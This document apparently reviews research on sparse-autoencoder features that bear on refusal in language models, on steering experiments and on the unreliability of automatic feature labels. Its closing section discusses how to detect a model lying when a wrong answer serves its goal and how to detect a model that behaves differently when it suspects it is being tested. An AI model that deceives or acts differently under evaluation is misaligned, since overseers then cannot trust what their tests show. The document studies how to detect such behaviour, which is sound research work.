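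Searching for the label "refusal" would not have found these features. Four of the Llama refusal features have automatic labels about advertising, the safe use of products, suitability for a purpose, and violence and its consequences. The labels came from passages of ordinary text, which rarely include a chatbot refusing a request, and an explainer can't describe a behavior that its examples don't contain. Yeo and colleagues therefore intervene on features first and consult the labels afterwards.

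### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. For each kind, they ranked features by how much more often each was active before the model declined such a request than before it answered a harmless one. They read the features at the token just before the reply, which should help find pre-refusal features. But a harm feature that remained active at that token would rank just as high, because the declined and answered cases differ in both the request and the response.

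The average difference in activations between declined harmful requests and answered harmless ones gives one direction, and the same comparison between declined and answered harmless requests gives another. If both directions represented refusal, they should be similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, which suggests that at least one partly represents something else. However, the second direction was less stable, and the models rarely declined harmless requests, so the estimate is rough.

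Steering had much the same effect whichever kind of refusal the features came from. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones in the test set. Adding the average direction of ten features raised refusals to 71–100% of harmful requests and 65–100% of harmless ones, the same trade-off that O'Brien and colleagues found. Random features had a much weaker effect.

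The way the model declined did vary. When the researchers steered Gemma with the difference-in-means direction for questions that treat it as a person, it cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for questions about the model as a person most often produced safety objections.

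The labels also depended on which requests GPT-4 was given. It labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on data about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on data about things the model can't do. Joad and colleagues conclude that the feature's meaning depends on context. The feature may instead respond to anything the model is about to decline, with each label describing only the requests in one dataset.

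### How many features take part

Joad and colleagues describe a core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked features for each kind, 878 to 893 were the same for all 11, depending on the layer. This overlap may be exaggerated because ten of the 11 rankings used the same pool of harmless requests. Also, most of the autoencoder's 16,384 features are probably never active at the one token studied. These would all tie at zero, so the same ones could fill the bottom of every list.

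Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report that 110 features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B take part in declining a large set of harmful requests. Most of these features have labels about code or punctuation. The totals are far higher than the seven and ten above mainly because they combine features from many individual requests, while Yeo and colleagues counted only those common to seven short lists. Neither method gives the true number of refusal features. Prakash and colleagues also report that some features stay inactive until others are switched off, so one inactive "refusal" feature is weak evidence that the model will comply.

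In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied refusals for lack of knowledge and found separate features in Qwen3-1.7B for refusal openings, apologies, official language and hedging. Steering with the opening feature made a refusal opening the most likely start in all 30 cases tested. But only about a third of the openings produced by steering led to actual refusals, the same share as when Kazei made the model start with such words without steering.

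### A feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer"

Chat models also describe themselves in stock phrases, such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines a feature in the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top-activating examples often open this way. If the label also describes the feature's effect, steering more strongly with it should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer.

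The researchers asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", took 12 answers to each, and repeated this at five steering strengths. For scale, the average residual stream vector has a length of about 1,577. They counted an answer as intact if it repeated no five-word phrase and at least 60% of its words were different:

| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety, compared with no steering | Intact answers |
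|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 58% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 94% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 100% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 46% | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 16% | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common in both directions. At +500, the model often replaced them with a contemplative voice, in one answer describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases. No answer at +1,000 contained a disclaimer, mainly because none of the answers were intact.

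Steering strongly with another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", turned 89% of the outputs into loops or jumbled words. It also almost eliminated philosophical words, so the curve alone could be mistaken for evidence of another change of voice.

The result is cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, although the new voice is different and appears when the feature is suppressed. The feature's label mentions disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Suppressing it at a strength of −200 cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety was 98% of normal, and 88.9% of answers were intact.

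The researchers conclude that a label like "AI self-disclaimer" describes how a feature behaves in its usual range, not everything its direction does. However, the Gemma result only partly conflicts with the label. Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from the label, and moderate strengthening left them at 97.2%, where there was little room for an increase. At −200, every answer used the "we" voice and most still had a disclaimer, so the new voice often accompanied the disclaimer instead of replacing it.

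For Qwen, a simpler explanation is that the original label was wrong. The researchers gave the feature's four top-activating answers to two instances of Claude, without saying what the feature was supposed to represent. Both instances described introspective reflection and did not mention disclaimers. A feature for introspective reflection could well produce a contemplative voice when strengthened.

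Two more instances received 12 answers steered at +500, and both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The steered answers included some about recipes and car repairs, while the original ones were all about the model itself, so "any topic" partly reflects the choice of prompts.

### Steering with several features at once

The same study tests whether features that seem dispensable one at a time are needed together. It combines the Qwen disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder, whose directions are all nearly perpendicular. At a strength of −500, suppressing only the philosophy feature left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three produced text structured like a recipe but with invented codes in place of content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

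Adding three vectors also makes a larger change than adding one. If they were exactly perpendicular, their sum would be $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ times as long as each. Here it was 1.91 times as long, so the joint change had a length of about 955. The fair comparison is therefore with single directions at −1,000, which changed the length and angle of the residual stream vector by nearly the same amount:

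| Change to the residual stream | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|
| All three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 each | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the change, produced no invented codes in 360 answers. They did other damage, including loops in up to 54% of answers. So the type of damage depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, though the evidence for invented codes is only seven answers, four of them recipes. The 95% confidence intervals for the joint condition and the single feature also overlap slightly.

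The joint condition's advantage over a single feature is less certain in the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint suppression broke 20.8% of answers to practical questions, compared with 12.5% for a single feature at the same total size and none for random directions. In Gemma, strengthening three features broke 58.3%, but strengthening one of them by a slightly larger total amount broke 38.9%. Much of the apparent joint effect may come from making a larger total change.

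The researchers conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing text with real content. The test doesn't establish this, because it subtracts a fixed vector whether or not the features are active. The researchers chose these features because they were much more active on questions about the model than on recipes. In a recipe, subtracting their directions probably removes little and mostly pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction. Ablation, which has no effect on an inactive feature, would be a better test of necessity.

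### Damage that the usual checks miss

The study's standard check can miss repetition in the steered text. It flags an answer only if the answer has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times. It flagged none of the Qwen answers at +500, although their word variety was less than half of normal. An answer that repeats "I ponder on the nature of" in every sentence can pass because no word appears six times in a row.

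Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number. If an ordinary 100-word answer uses 65 different words and a steered answer of the same length uses 30, the steered answer has 46% of the normal variety. This measure can miss jumbled text, which may use many different words. Steering with one set of three features broke more than half of the answers but raised variety above normal.

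Measuring the text's probability under the unsteered model can be misleading here, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a genuine change of voice. When the researchers screened 50 Qwen features for changes of voice, using the standard check and a limit on improbability, one feature passed. Its answers were words separated by commas, in a pattern regular enough to stay within the limit. The contemplative voice would have exceeded that limit, so the screen doesn't show how often labels miss a second voice.

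Steering can also change how a model writes without this kind of damage. Strengthening a feature for AI capabilities in Llama put the feature's typical vocabulary into 50–80% of answers about soup, engines and tyres. Word variety stayed normal, and 83.3% of the answers were intact. Llama's autoencoder was the only one of the three trained on the chat model itself, which may have helped, but the models also differ in other ways.

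### Identity, deception and suspicion of being tested

Features about identity have the same ambiguity even when their labels are accurate. Templeton and colleagues found that the features active when Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions about itself included ones for ghosts and other spirits, and for people who say they are fine when they aren't. Much of the text a model learns from portrays AI in these terms, so such features may track a familiar way of writing about machines. The researchers warn that a feature for self-awareness doesn't show that the model is self-aware.

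"Scaling Monosemanticity" distinguishes knowing about lies from actually lying, and this distinction also applies to deception features. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked the model to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although the word was still in its context. Strengthening a feature for internal conflict made the model admit that it couldn't forget. This shows that the feature can affect whether the model answers honestly, but not that the original answer was a deliberate lie.

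To show that a feature tracks lying, researchers would need to know which questions the model can answer correctly. If it says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, this might be a mistake, but a mistake is much less likely if it answers "Canberra" in a neutral conversation and "Sydney" when a wrong answer would help it achieve a goal. A deception feature should be more active in that case than when the model makes a mistake, and it should stay inactive when the model accurately summarises a story about a liar. The prompt also must not mention lying, because the feature could then be responding to the instruction.

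Suspicion of being tested is harder to measure because there is no ground truth to compare it with. A feature labelled "evaluation" could instead respond to conversations about tests or to the layout of benchmark questions.

Suppressing such a feature and looking for worse behavior would be a more direct test, but it would need careful controls. If the model behaves worse only in tests, the feature may affect how it responds to being tested. If it behaves equally badly in ordinary conversations, the intervention may have weakened its safety training. Random directions are a useful comparison, but they also affect the model. In the steering-grid study, random changes as large as the joint one cut Qwen's word variety by about a third.
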